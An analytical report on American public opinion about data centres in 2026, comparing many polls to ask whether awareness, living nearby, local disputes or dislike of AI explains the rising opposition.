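Many people have an opinion of data centres without knowing much about them. Pew Research Center's *Awareness of data centers varies by demographic, political group* (2026) found that in January a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them, half had heard a little and a quarter had heard a lot. Only 21% of POLITICO's respondents were very confident in their answers about what data centres do. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that most Americans still felt they did not know a lot about data centres, and that this unfamiliarity added to their unease.

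These figures suggest that better information might win people over. Pew's data point the other way. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) compares people who had heard a lot with people who had heard a little:

| Data centres are mostly bad for | Heard a lot | Heard a little |
|---|---|---|
| Home energy costs | 67% | 42% |
| The environment | 63% | 48% |
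| Quality of life nearby | 51% | 35% |
| Local jobs | 26% | 16% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 13% |

People who have heard more about data centres are more negative about every effect, including jobs and taxes, where the industry has its best arguments. That doesn't prove that information turns people against data centres, because opponents may seek out news about them. In January, men were about twice as likely as women to have heard a lot (34% to 16%), yet women are more firmly opposed.

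Growing awareness could explain part of the change during 2026. If by August everyone who had heard nothing in January had adopted the views of people who had heard a little, the share who thought data centres were bad for quality of life nearby would have risen from 30% to about 39%. It actually reached 49%, about what we would expect from Pew's January figures if almost everyone had heard a lot. Awareness has not grown that much. In the Rainey Center's surveys, the share of voters who were "very aware" of data centre construction rose from 37% in February to 45% in May.

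Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, interpreted the shift the same way in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). He said people had changed their view of what data centres do to an area, as well as becoming more familiar with them.

The share of Americans who strongly oppose data centres varies less between polls than the share who oppose them at all. It was 48% in Gallup's March poll, 45% in the National Security Institute's June survey and 45% in a poll covered by TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Heatmap's figure, more than 60%, is the exception. In Public First's two summer polls, where people could choose a neutral answer, 41% and 46% opposed a data centre. Roughly 45% of adults therefore seem to be firm opponents, and another 20% to 25% seem to oppose a data centre only when they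 have to choose.

Supporters are less firm than opponents. Only 7% of Gallup's respondents were strongly in favour. In POLITICO's January poll, support for a local data centre halved if the centre would add $10 a month to energy bills. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, told Plautz and Marshall that a drop like that shows how fragile the support is.

The National Security Institute asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would get them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would want more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. The answers are hypothetical, and people may name a high price to show their dislike.

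Emerson's and POLITICO's polls differ on whether undecided people are making up their minds. In Emerson's, the neutral share fell from 25% in December to 10% in July and opposition rose by 21 points, which suggests that undecided people are mostly deciding against data centres. In POLITICO's, the neutral share barely moved, from 36% to 35%, while opposition rose by 13 points and support fell by 13.

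### Can campaigners change people's minds?

Opinion on data centres could still change, and the best evidence is how much it has already shifted within a year. Neither party has made data centres its own issue, which also leaves room for change. In the Rainey Center's May survey, 38% of voters trusted Democrats more on data centres and 38% trusted Republicans more. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), written for the campaign group Climate Power, describes voters' views as "deeply fluid". Global Strategy Group surveyed 2,070 registered voters on 9–19 April and found them receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power.

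The Rainey Center polled 1,010 registered voters from an online panel on 15–18 May (*Data Centers*, 2026). It found that 29% had a favourable view of data centres and 48% an unfavourable one. The pollsters then gave them a statement that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. In response, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% less, a net gain of 31 points. A promise to upgrade the local electricity grid produced a net gain of 33 points.

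All eight arguments the Rainey Center tested also did well, with net scores of 24 to 37 points. The centre concluded that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts".

The tests don't support such a strong claim. A voter who becomes "somewhat more supportive" may still be opposed, and the Rainey Center did not report how many changed sides. Its respondents also didn't hear an opponent's reply, as they would in a real campaign. Even after the statement about water, 57% of voters said their support had not changed or were unsure.

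One of the descriptions was also misleading. Voters heard that Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge required technology companies to generate their own electricity, and 56% supported it. A later question explained that the pledge is voluntary, and only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough. Just 9% already knew that companies had signed it.

Opinion moved less in a poll by the centre-left think tank Third Way, described in *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026). When respondents were asked about data centres built the "right way", with no water use and no electricity costs passed on to customers, only 43% supported building them in their state, and 41% were opposed. In June, Third Way held an online discussion with 100 swing voters. Most found congressional testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, unpersuasive, and one said he was "selling his own medicine".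 Companies have the most to gain from persuading the public, but people may discount what they say.

People prefer conditions on data centre construction to either promises or a halt. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports a message test in which respondents heard an argument for building more data centres and then one of two replies. The reply that called for making companies protect consumers and pay their fair share had a net score of +44, 40 points higher than the reply that called for slowing or stopping construction.

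By the summer, however, halting new data centres was popular too. Meyer reported that a majority in Heatmap's May poll supported a national moratorium (a temporary ban) in some form. According to Route Fifty, supporters of a permanent ban in their state outnumbered opponents by 20 percentage points in August.

Outside the tests, the industry's arguments have been losing support. The Rainey Center asked voters to choose between making it easier to build data centres in the United States and putting local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centres went overseas. Local concerns led by 10 points in February and by 20 points in May.

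## Are people who live near data centres more hostile?

People who live near a working data centre have much the same opinion of data centres as everyone else. Residents of rural counties with a dispute over a data centre are more negative than average, but only about 1% of American voters live in such counties.

### Within five miles

Pew Research Center has made the largest comparison of people near data centres with people farther away. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) uses locations from Data Center Map, an industry database that listed more than 3,000 working data centres and over 1,500 planned ones in February 2026. It found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data centre, and another 4% live within five miles of only a planned one.

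In Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults, people who lived within that distance of a data centre and people who lived farther away had similar views of what data centres do to the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. Those who lived nearby were also no more likely to have heard about data centres.

Seets and Radde gave no separate percentages for the two groups, but a survey this large would have revealed quite a small difference. If 42% of respondents lived near a data centre, there were about 3,600 people in one group and 4,900 in the other. The margin of error for a gap between them combines the sampling error of both:

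margin for the gap = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 3,600 + 0.25 ÷ 4,900) = 2.2 points

Weighting would widen that to perhaps 3 points, so people within five miles are unlikely to be more than a few points more negative than those farther away.

Pew's survey could still have missed strong hostility among people close enough to hear a data centre, because it counted everyone within five miles as living nearby. A circle with a five-mile radius has 25 times the area of one with a one-mile radius, so if people were spread evenly, only one in 25 of those within five miles would live within a mile. If these closest neighbours were 30 points more negative than everyone else, they would make the whole circle only 1.2 points more negative, a difference too small for Pew's survey to detect. The real share within a mile is probably higher than one in 25, because nine in ten data centres stand within five miles of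 another and the wide circles overlap more than the small ones, but the effect could still be too small to detect.

Since 87% of working data centres are in urban areas, people who live near one are mostly city dwellers. City dwellers lean Democratic, and Democrats dislike data centres more than Republicans do, so we would expect people near data centres to be slightly more negative even if the buildings had no effect on them. Simply comparing people who live near data centres with people who live farther away can't separate the effect of the buildings from the effect of politics.

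Many operating data centres also differ from the ones that now cause disputes. An older server building in a business district may look like any other office block. In Prince William County, Virginia, developers wanted to build as many as 37 data centres on 1,700 acres. Someone used to living near an older server building may still object to a development of that size.

Pew's result is also weak evidence about people who face a new project. Only about one in ten of the people it counted as living near a data centre had only a planned one nearby. If that tenth were 20 points more negative than everyone else, the group as a whole would be only 2 points more negative. And Pew interviewed its respondents in January, before opposition rose fastest in the spring.

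### Eight percent of opponents and eight percent of voters

Milltown Partners' May poll, published as *Behind the Backlash* (2026), found that only 8% of people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of all voters who know of one near theirs.

Bove reports that 23% of all respondents thought there might be a data centre near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. Among opponents, the share who knew for sure was also 8%, so the concentration ratio is 8% ÷ 8%, or 1. Voters who knew of a data centre near home were therefore as likely to be opponents as other voters.

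The calculation is easier to follow in numbers of people. Axios reports that 34% of Milltown's respondents would oppose a data centre near their home and 38% would support one. If those 34% are the opponents, the figures work out like this:

| | All respondents | Know of one near home | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6,872 | 550 | 6,322 |
| Opponents | 2,336 | 187 | 2,149 |
| Rate of opposition | 34% | 34% | 34% |

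If the 550 had been twice as likely as the average voter to be opposed, they would have made up 16% of opponents. A headline could still have read "Few opponents live near a data centre", even though the neighbours would have been very hostile.

Other polls that spring found far more opposition than Milltown did. The concentration ratio doesn't depend on the overall level of opposition, only on the accuracy of the two 8% shares. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. Sampling error matters more. For 550 people the usual formula gives a margin of about 4 points, but Milltown's overall margin was two and a half times what the formula gives. Widened by the same factor, the margin for the 550 is about 10 points, so their true rate of opposition could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, and the ratio from 0.7 to 1.3. A journalist may also have applied one figure to two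 groups by mistake, since Axios gives the 8% for opponents only.

One reason to expect a ratio above 1 is that people who know of a data centre nearby have probably paid more attention to the subject, and attentive people are more negative. In Pew Research Center's January survey, people who had heard a lot about data centres were about 1.3 times as likely to think them bad for nearby quality of life as everyone who had heard anything about them. If Milltown's 550 were at all like Pew's attentive group, they should have been more opposed than average. They weren't, which suggests that living near a familiar data centre doesn't bother most people much, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

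### How many people know what is nearby?

Estimates of how many Americans live near a data centre range from 8% to 45%, depending on what the question means by near.

| Measure of nearness, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Know of a data centre near home | 8% of voters | Milltown Partners, May |
| Think there may be one near home, including those who know | 23% of voters | Milltown Partners, May |
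| Hear a lot or some about data centre activity in their community | 35% of voters | Global Strategy Group, April |
| Live within five miles of a working one | 38% of Americans | Seets and Radde, February |
| Live within five miles of a working or planned one | 42% of Americans | Seets and Radde, February |
| Have heard about data centres being built in their community | 45% of respondents | Blue Rose Research, February |

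The last figure comes from Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Far fewer people than that can live near a construction site, so many respondents must have been thinking of a community much larger than their neighbourhood.

If everyone who said they knew of a data centre near home was right, roughly 30% of Americans live within five miles of one without being sure of it. Some of them would reasonably say that a building four miles away is not near their home. Others have never noticed it, so they are unlikely to resent it.

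Voters surveyed by Change Research in April were about 20 points more opposed to a new data centre near their home than to building them across the country. But in Pew's survey, how close people actually lived to a data centre made little difference to their answers. One possible explanation is that people asked about a new data centre imagine what they would lose, such as a view, a quiet street or a predictable power bill, while those who already live near one have grown used to it. Some residents moved in after it opened and didn't mind it, and people who did mind may have left. If any of this is right, people near proposed data centres should be more hostile than people near working ones.

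### Working sites and disputed ones

Global Strategy Group surveyed voters in April and sorted them by county, using Heatmap's record of data centre projects and the disputes around them. Some lived in counties with existing data centres and some in counties with upcoming ones, where a developer had plans, had started building or was holding land for one. A county counted as contested if a project there had been cancelled, if Heatmap had observed opposition, or if the local government had blocked a project or passed an ordinance restricting data centres.

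A national poll of 1,003 people would have included hardly anyone from rural contested counties, so the pollster interviewed 260 more people there, for a total of 272. It also raised the number of voters from contested cities and suburbs to 472.

Nationally, 39% of voters had a favourable view of data centres and 35% an unfavourable one. In the contested rural counties, 34% were favourable and 46% unfavourable. The 11-point gap in unfavourable views is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points. The concentration ratio is 46 ÷ 35, or 1.3. All other groups, including voters in contested cities and suburbs and in counties with upcoming data centres, were close to the national average.

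The groups also differed in how much they heard about data centres in their own community:

| Voters in counties with | Hear a lot or some about local data centre activity |
|---|---|
| Contested data centres, rural | 54% |
| Contested data centres, urban or suburban | 46% |
| Upcoming data centres | 43% |
| Existing data centres | 38% |
| All voters | 35% |

Voters in counties with existing data centres had heard only slightly more about them than the average voter, which fits Pew's finding that people who live near data centres are no more aware of them. Disputes over projects seem to get far more attention than finished data centres.

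The survey can't show that a proposal made rural voters hostile, because Heatmap classed a county as contested partly on evidence of local opposition. Counties with hostile residents would have ended up in that group whatever caused the hostility. But the same definition applied to cities and suburbs, where residents of contested counties were no more negative than the country as a whole. Population is one likely reason for the difference, since a project in a county of 20,000 people affects a large share of them, while most residents of a county of a million live far from it and may never hear of it.

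In Climate Power's polling, a majority of voters in contested rural counties said they would support a local data centre powered by clean energy, though the share was smaller than among voters overall. Answering did not commit them to anything, so the result shows only that many of these voters were not opposed to data centres in every case.

At most 12 of the original 1,003 voters, about 1%, lived in contested rural counties. That makes it possible to compare how much of the opposition comes from each kind of neighbour.

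| Definition of a neighbour | Share of population | Concentration ratio | Share of people negative about data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives within five miles of a working or planned data centre | 42% | about 1 | about 42% |
| Knows of a data centre near home | 8% | about 1 | about 8% |
| Votes in a rural county with a contested data centre | about 1% | 1.3 | about 2% |

The broadest group includes two-fifths of the country, and most people in it have no particular connection to a data centre. The most hostile group is tiny. Opinion could be much more hostile in the few streets around a disputed site, but even fewer people live there.

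Opposition to data centres appears stronger in local votes than in national polls. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) found that opponents won all 42 local ballot questions on 3 November 2026, with a median of 77% of the vote. In national polls, 63% to 72% of people who took a side were opposed.

### What happens to opinion when a project arrives?

To measure how a proposed data centre affects local opinion, a researcher would poll a town before the developer announced the project and again afterwards. The researcher would also poll a similar town with no project at the same two times, because opinion may have been changing everywhere. The effect of the proposal is the change in the first town minus the change in the second.

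Research on public opinion of data centres is still limited, according to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions. Local polls are expensive, and nobody knows in advance which towns developers will choose. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) tried a cheaper method, asking language models to answer a questionnaire as if they were local residents. The simulated residents of Taylor County, Texas, were more supportive of a data centre than those of Loudoun County, Virginia, who were mostly neutral. But the answers varied with the model, and the researchers warned that simulated answers may not substitute for the views of real residents.

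Virginia offers the closest real-world version of the ideal comparison. It has more data centres than any other state, with 398 working and 287 planned in February 2026. Most of the early ones were built in the north, near Washington, and pollsters have asked people in several parts of the state about data centres since 2023.

*In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* (Halper, Clement and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in March 2023 to 35% three years later. The Washington Post and the Schar School at George Mason University polled 1,002 registered voters the first time and 1,101 voters the second. Between those polls, in December 2024 and January 2025, the Wilder School of public affairs at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) asked 806 adults whether the state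 should allow more data centres. Cardinal News (2026), a Virginia news site, compared the regions in the two Post-Schar School polls and in a later VCU poll.

| Survey | Positive answer | Virginia | North | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post and Schar School, March 2023 | Comfortable with one in their community | 69% | 58% | 79% |
| Post and Schar School, March 2023 | Support a tax break for data centres | 61% | 55% | 68% |
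| VCU, winter 2024–25 | Allow more in the state | 46% | 40% | 52% |
| VCU, summer 2026 | Support a tax break for data centres | 25% | | 31% |

The 2023 figures for northern Virginia cover the outer suburbs, where data centres were spreading fastest. About 42% of voters there were already uncomfortable or unsure, compared with 31% in the whole state, a concentration ratio of nearly 1.4. Living near construction seems to have mattered then, when few people elsewhere had thought about the subject.

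Opinion of data centres then worsened across the state. By March 2026, most voters in every region were uncomfortable with a data centre in their community. Voters in the west were still friendlier than those in the rest of the state, by 6 to 10 points in every row of the table. Between 2023 and 2026, support for the tax break fell by 37 points in the west and 36 points statewide.

During those years developers also brought projects to the west. Google plans a data centre in Botetourt County, and residents have opposed projects there and in Wythe County. Support fell about as much in the west, where projects were new, as in the north, where they were familiar. It should have fallen faster in the west if the arrival of projects were the main reason for opposition.

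This comparison is rough because the Schar School and VCU worded the tax question differently, and a regional sample of 200 people has a margin of error of 7 points. Most people in western Virginia also live far from any project, so the regional figures could miss a much sharper change in Botetourt. Cardinal News points out that the county's site is in a business park, where nobody is losing farmland, yet residents objected.

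Virginians are no more opposed to data centres than other Americans, despite having the most of any state. In a June poll for the Virginia League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, 65% of respondents opposed a large data centre in their community, according to the Augusta Free Press. The National Security Institute found the same figure nationally that month.

Virginians may have noticed the costs of data centres sooner than other Americans. In March, 59% of the state's voters thought data centres were harming the local environment and 57% thought they were raising home energy bills. Two months earlier, fewer than 40% of Americans had given Pew comparable answers, though Pew worded its questions differently and a quarter of its respondents had heard nothing about data centres. In Virginia, 56% of voters also thought data centres had a positive effect on job growth, which may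 be why Virginians worry more about the costs without being more opposed.

### Other states, towns and countryside

Most other evidence shows small differences between places. In the December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters by Caltech and YouGov, over 60% opposed a very large data centre in their local area, and Clark and Halsey found little variation between regions. They also compared California, New York, Texas and Florida, and found that opposition exceeded support even in Texas, a Republican state where construction is growing fast. Florida seemed the most favourable of the four, although it has far fewer large data centres than the others, and local objections had put its two big proposals on hold.

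The survey could have missed moderate differences between states. A state with 8% of the country's voters would have had about 180 respondents, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Two such states would have to differ by around 10 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. Everyone in the survey had also just read the same information about how much water and electricity a data centre uses, which may have made answers more alike across places.

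Gallup's March poll found more opposition in the Midwest (a concentration ratio of 1.1) than in the West (0.9). The Midwest has fewer working data centres than the West (655 to 807) but more planned ones (419 to 277). This fits the idea that people respond to proposals more than to existing buildings, but two regions are too few to establish it, since they differ in many other ways.

New York doesn't fit that idea. It had 148 working data centres and only six planned ones in February, yet it became the first state to freeze new construction, The Next Web reported. A rush of local projects therefore doesn't explain the politicians' decision.

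Pennsylvania has 78 working data centres and 51 planned. In an August poll covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a majority of likely voters in every age group opposed data centre development, including 83% of those under 30 and 71% of those aged 30 to 44. Governor Josh Shapiro, who had once been keener on data centres, said he changed his position after listening to residents of places like Archbald, a small town with six data centre campuses under construction. Local disputes can thus affect state policy, and news of them can reach voters who live far away.

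Rural people used to be more welcoming to data centres than city people. In VCU's poll of early 2025, rural Virginians were more open to them than people in Northern Virginia or Richmond, and VCU suggested this was because rural areas had space and wanted the tax revenue. By August 2026 the difference had largely gone. TechRadar reports that Heatmap's national poll found opposition in both rural and urban communities.

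The change came as developers moved to the countryside. Two-thirds of planned data centres are in rural areas, and 39% are in counties that have none today, so many rural residents who thought of data centres as something elsewhere are now hearing about one nearby. That may have hardened their opinions, but opinion also hardened in urban areas, where only a third of the sites are planned.

### Loudoun County, where the neighbours gain

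If neighbours weighed benefits against drawbacks, Loudoun County, Virginia, ought to be the friendliest place in America to data centres. It has the world's largest concentration of them, with 176 by one count, more than twice as many as any other American county. Some of Amazon's stand 50 feet from houses. The computer equipment inside the data centres has become the county's largest source of personal-property tax, a levy on movable possessions such as vehicles and machinery.

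A Redfin analysis found that the tax brought in about 639% more per resident than 15 years earlier, compared with a 91% rise in neighbouring Fairfax County. Education spending rose 77%, to $2,955 per resident, and teachers' pay rose about 40%, to roughly $83,000. Redfin's economist, Yingqi Xu, cautioned that public spending doesn't rise dollar for dollar with the revenue.

Loudoun also lowered property taxes by 30% over a decade. Yet in the March poll by the Post and the Schar School, 51% of the 160 voters surveyed in the county thought data centres were making their tax bills worse. While 51% saw a benefit for local government funding, 25% saw a positive effect on local property tax rates. Each figure could be off by about 8 points, so probably no more than about a third of the county's voters credited data centres with helping tax rates. Terry Clower, a professor of public policy at George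 Mason University, said he was surprised, and blamed the technology companies' messaging.

A simpler explanation may be that rising house values have offset the cut in the tax rate. A homeowner's tax bill is the rate multiplied by the assessed value of the house, and house values in Loudoun have risen. At a rate of $1 per $100 of value, the owner of a $500,000 house pays $5,000. If the rate then falls by 30% and the value of the house rises to $800,000, the bill becomes $5,600. The owner pays $600 more and never sees the $8,000 bill that would have come without the cut. Even with a 30% rate cut, the bill rises whenever the value of the house increases by more than about 43%.

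David Spahr, a retiree who has lived in the county for three decades, told Halper and colleagues that data centre revenue kept taxes down while house values rose, and called the effect generally positive. Mark Lauzier, a government worker from the Leesburg area, thought the construction was "driven by money and greed". Matt Ferris, a Redfin agent, said his clients cared more about the disruption than the tax gain.

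The benefit may also be too small or too indirect to change many people's views. The rise in Loudoun's education spending comes to about $1,300 a year per resident, and not all of it is due to data centres. In the National Security Institute's survey, the median rebate needed to gain the support of people who did not support a local data centre was $10,000 overall, but $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000. Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the country. A direct payment may not work either. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) concluded in November that Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired.

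Neighbouring Prince William County, which has 77 data centres, gained almost as visibly. The Next Web reported that the county cut its tax rate on homes by about 18% between 2022 and 2025, from $1.12 to $0.92 per $100 of property value, and that its education spending per resident rose 82%. In April 2026 its supervisors nevertheless gave up their legal defence of the 1,700-acre campus, which would have stood beside a Civil War battlefield.

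## Is opposition to data centres really opposition to AI?

People who oppose data centres mainly object to what they think the buildings do to water supplies, energy bills and daily life, rather than to AI. At least a third of them do not expect AI to harm the country. Dislike of AI makes data centres less popular, especially among Democrats and young adults, but it seems to account for no more than about a third of the opposition and very little of its rise during 2026.

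Commentators have offered two explanations for opposition to data centres. One is that people judge a data centre as they would a factory or a landfill, weighing jobs and tax revenue against noise, pollution and cost. The other is that a data centre stands for AI and the companies that sell it, so people who have no vote on the technology oppose the building instead. If the first explanation is right, many of the 60% or so who oppose a local data centre may not be opponents of AI.

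### Judging a data centre like a factory

In November 2025 Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov about four kinds of facility that a company might build in their area. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

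| Facility | Score |
|---|---|
| E-commerce warehouse | 0.61 |
| Car factory | 0.57 |
| Data centre | 0.51 |
| Petrochemical plant | 0.37 |

Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centres "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby". Two-thirds of his respondents thought a data centre would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs and about as many expected economic growth.

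People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But people who expect higher bills may also expect more pollution or fewer jobs. When Ansolabehere held those other beliefs constant, the link between expected prices and support shrank by about half. Expected quality of life then had a link with support nearly three times as strong as any other belief, according to the Salata Institute, or twice as strong as electricity prices, according to Axios.

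The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about AI. Quality of life is such a broad idea that people who dislike a project will almost automatically say it would make life worse, so a strong link between that belief and support was nearly guaranteed. Ansolabehere also measured no beliefs about AI, so he could not have detected even a large effect of people's views on the technology.

In April 2026 Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they favoured or opposed a data centre in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. According to The Washington Times (2026), 22% raised quality of life, 20% living costs, 16% pollution and 14% general negative views of AI. The blogger Andy Masley, who thinks the backlash is about the buildings, points out that 13% raised a specific worry about AI. The 14% and the 13% may overlap,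 so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

Gallup also found that 78% of people worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who were not worried. The gap between people who were and were not worried about the availability and cost of energy was much smaller (73% to 65%).

In March, researchers at Caltech asked 2,187 people to name their main environmental concern about data centres. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, report that 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% contaminated groundwater and 5% noise. The question was about the environment, so AI was unlikely to appear among the answers.

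Higher energy bills could also turn supporters into opponents. Plautz and Marshall reported that in POLITICO's January poll, 48% of people who had said they could support a data centre would oppose it if it added $25 a month to energy bills.

People's stated reasons may understate the part AI plays. Gallup had already told respondents that the data centre was for AI, so some opponents may have thought that objection too obvious to write down. Water use is also easier to describe than unease about a technology. When the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia listed five factors in June, including "AI development", nearly 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had influenced them. That method probably overstates AI's part, because it is easy to agree that a listed factor mattered.

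### Warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants

The same institute ran an experiment to find out what makes data centres different, reported in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026). It asked 809 American adults how they would feel about having a facility within 10 miles of home, and randomly assigned each person a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Random assignment made the four groups comparable, and because each person was asked about only one facility, nobody was ranking them side by side.

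The researchers chose the other three because each shares some features with a data centre. People associate warehouses with Amazon, as they associate data centres with AI companies, but warehouses employ more people and use fewer resources. A nuclear plant raises environmental fears without the link to big technology firms. A landfill takes up land but is plainly necessary.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred a nuclear plant to a data centre. They expected data centres to benefit their own town the least, but rated the national benefits of data centres almost as high as those of nuclear plants. Data centres were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home.

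The researchers also asked people to write down their thoughts. One in three of those shown a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15% of those shown a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were sceptical. About 200 people were shown each facility, so the gap of some 18 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the sceptical fifth was only about six people.

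People also rated data centre developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead. They rated warehouse builders the least opportunistic.

The National Security Institute concluded that when people are asked about a data centre, they judge the AI industry as a whole. Maura Austin, a University of Virginia researcher, gave this as an opinion in Kutner's (2026) *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*: "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

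The experiment doesn't establish this. Expected benefits to the town strongly influenced whether people accepted a facility, as the first explanation predicts. Data centres differ from warehouses in jobs and resource use as well as in their link to AI, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of AI. Even the low opinion of developers may result from the lack of jobs, as Cole herself suggests.

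### Not only in other people's backyards

Another argument for the AI explanation is that opposition to data centres isn't only local. In "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) opposition, people resist a building next door but would accept it elsewhere. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that the backlash is different, because about 70% of people in both parties oppose data centres whether or not they live near one.

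Polls support that point. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that in February 52% of respondents would not support data centres near where people live, and another 8% objected only to one in their own community. By that measure, about one objector in eight is a NIMBY. In the March survey by Clark and colleagues, 35% wanted a national ban on data centres and 20% opposed a ban.

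Someone can oppose data centres everywhere without opposing AI, for example because they believe that data centres drain rivers. Climate Power measured opposition to building data centres near people's homes, and distance from homes would not matter to someone who objected to the technology itself.

Garimella attributes the opposition to a lack of jobs, distrust of the companies and doubts about what AI is worth. He quotes Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for Congress in Michigan, who described a buzzing warehouse that takes a town's power so that someone else can ask ChatGPT "meaningless questions". El-Sayed's complaint combines the two explanations. People judge a building partly by its purpose, so those who see little use in AI will see little benefit to set against the noise and the bills.

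### When the building has a different purpose

Describing the same data centre with different purposes is a better test of AI's influence. Merely mentioning AI made little difference in Change Research's April poll. Public First named other purposes in its August poll for ITIF and found larger differences. The table shows net support (supporters minus opponents) for building more data centres in America.

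| | For banking, video and photos | For training AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | −20 |
| People planning to vote Democratic | +14 | −12 | −26 |
| People planning to vote Republican | +35 | +22 | −13 |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | −23 |

Democrats and young adults, who are the most hostile to AI, reacted most strongly to a building being intended for AI. Offices for a new AI laboratory had net support of +5, only seven points above a data centre for training AI, although offices presumably use far less water and power. A building's purpose therefore seems to matter more than its type. Seb Wride of Public First said the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general" as well as worry about water and energy.

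In the same poll, net support for a data centre in the respondent's own community, with no purpose given, was −20, which is 18 points lower than for an AI data centre somewhere in America. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49% would rather leave it empty and 33% would rather have a data centre there.

Banking may also be an unusually favourable comparison, since everyone has a use for it. Data centres for government records had net support of +11, and using them as the comparison instead reduces the effect of AI from 20 points to 13.

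An earlier poll probably doesn't show the larger effect reported from it. Davis, in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, reported that Republican support fell from 49% for an ordinary data centre to 24% for one that trains AI. But in its February survey, Echelon Insights had asked 1,002 voters whether AI training would make them more or less likely to support a data centre. The 24% are therefore probably those who said it would make them more likely to, and many of the others may have supported the project all along. Stack Infrastructure, a data centre company, partly funds Davis's column.

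### The effect of safety rules

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Of those polled, 57% would keep a data centre with no AI-specific rules out of their community and 21% would allow it. If the data centre came with AI safety rules, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

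AI safety rules do nothing about noise, water or power bills, so the 19-point fall in opposition is some of the best evidence that part of the opposition is about AI. On a generous reading, a third of the opponents (19 out of 57 points) objected mainly to unregulated AI.

The true share is probably smaller. The phrase "no AI-specific rules" may make a project sound reckless, which would raise opposition to the first version. Voters also tend to support a data centre more when a poll adds almost any concession. In Echelon's poll, promises about electricity costs, water and job training raised support above 50% in most groups.

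The institute also reported that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question on which only 47% of all voters accepted one. They fit a different question, in which voters chose between a data centre with rules and one without. On that question 74% preferred the one with rules, but a voter who wanted neither could still have chosen it.

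The institute calls its research independent, but it also advocates regulation of AI, and its main finding is that regulation would solve the industry's problem with the public. The institute's advocacy doesn't make the figures wrong, but it may have affected which offers the pollsters put to voters.

### The same people, four months apart

If people oppose data centres because of what they think of AI, their opinions of the two should change together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania unintentionally tested this with two surveys of adult citizens in 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes the first, of 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March. The second, in June and July, included 1,241 of the same people.

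The pollsters asked whether people would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area". The question did not mention AI, but it was one of a set about AI, and the others may have influenced the answers. One asked whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both.

| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% |
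| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| Difference | 7.0 points | 21.1 points |

The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also compares the 1,241 people's answers with the ones they gave earlier, so a difference in who was sampled can't explain the changes. Among these people, opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points (uncertainty range 9.0 to 16.1). The share expecting harm from AI fell by 1.4 points, which could easily reflect no real change.

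The last row of the table shows the smallest possible share of adults who oppose a local data centre without expecting AI to harm the country. In the summer, this group would have included 21.1% of adults even if everyone who expected harm also opposed a data centre. It would have made up 35% of all opponents, compared with 14% in the spring. Some of these people may have narrower complaints about AI, since 58% of adults expected it to be bad for jobs, but they are not hostile to it overall.

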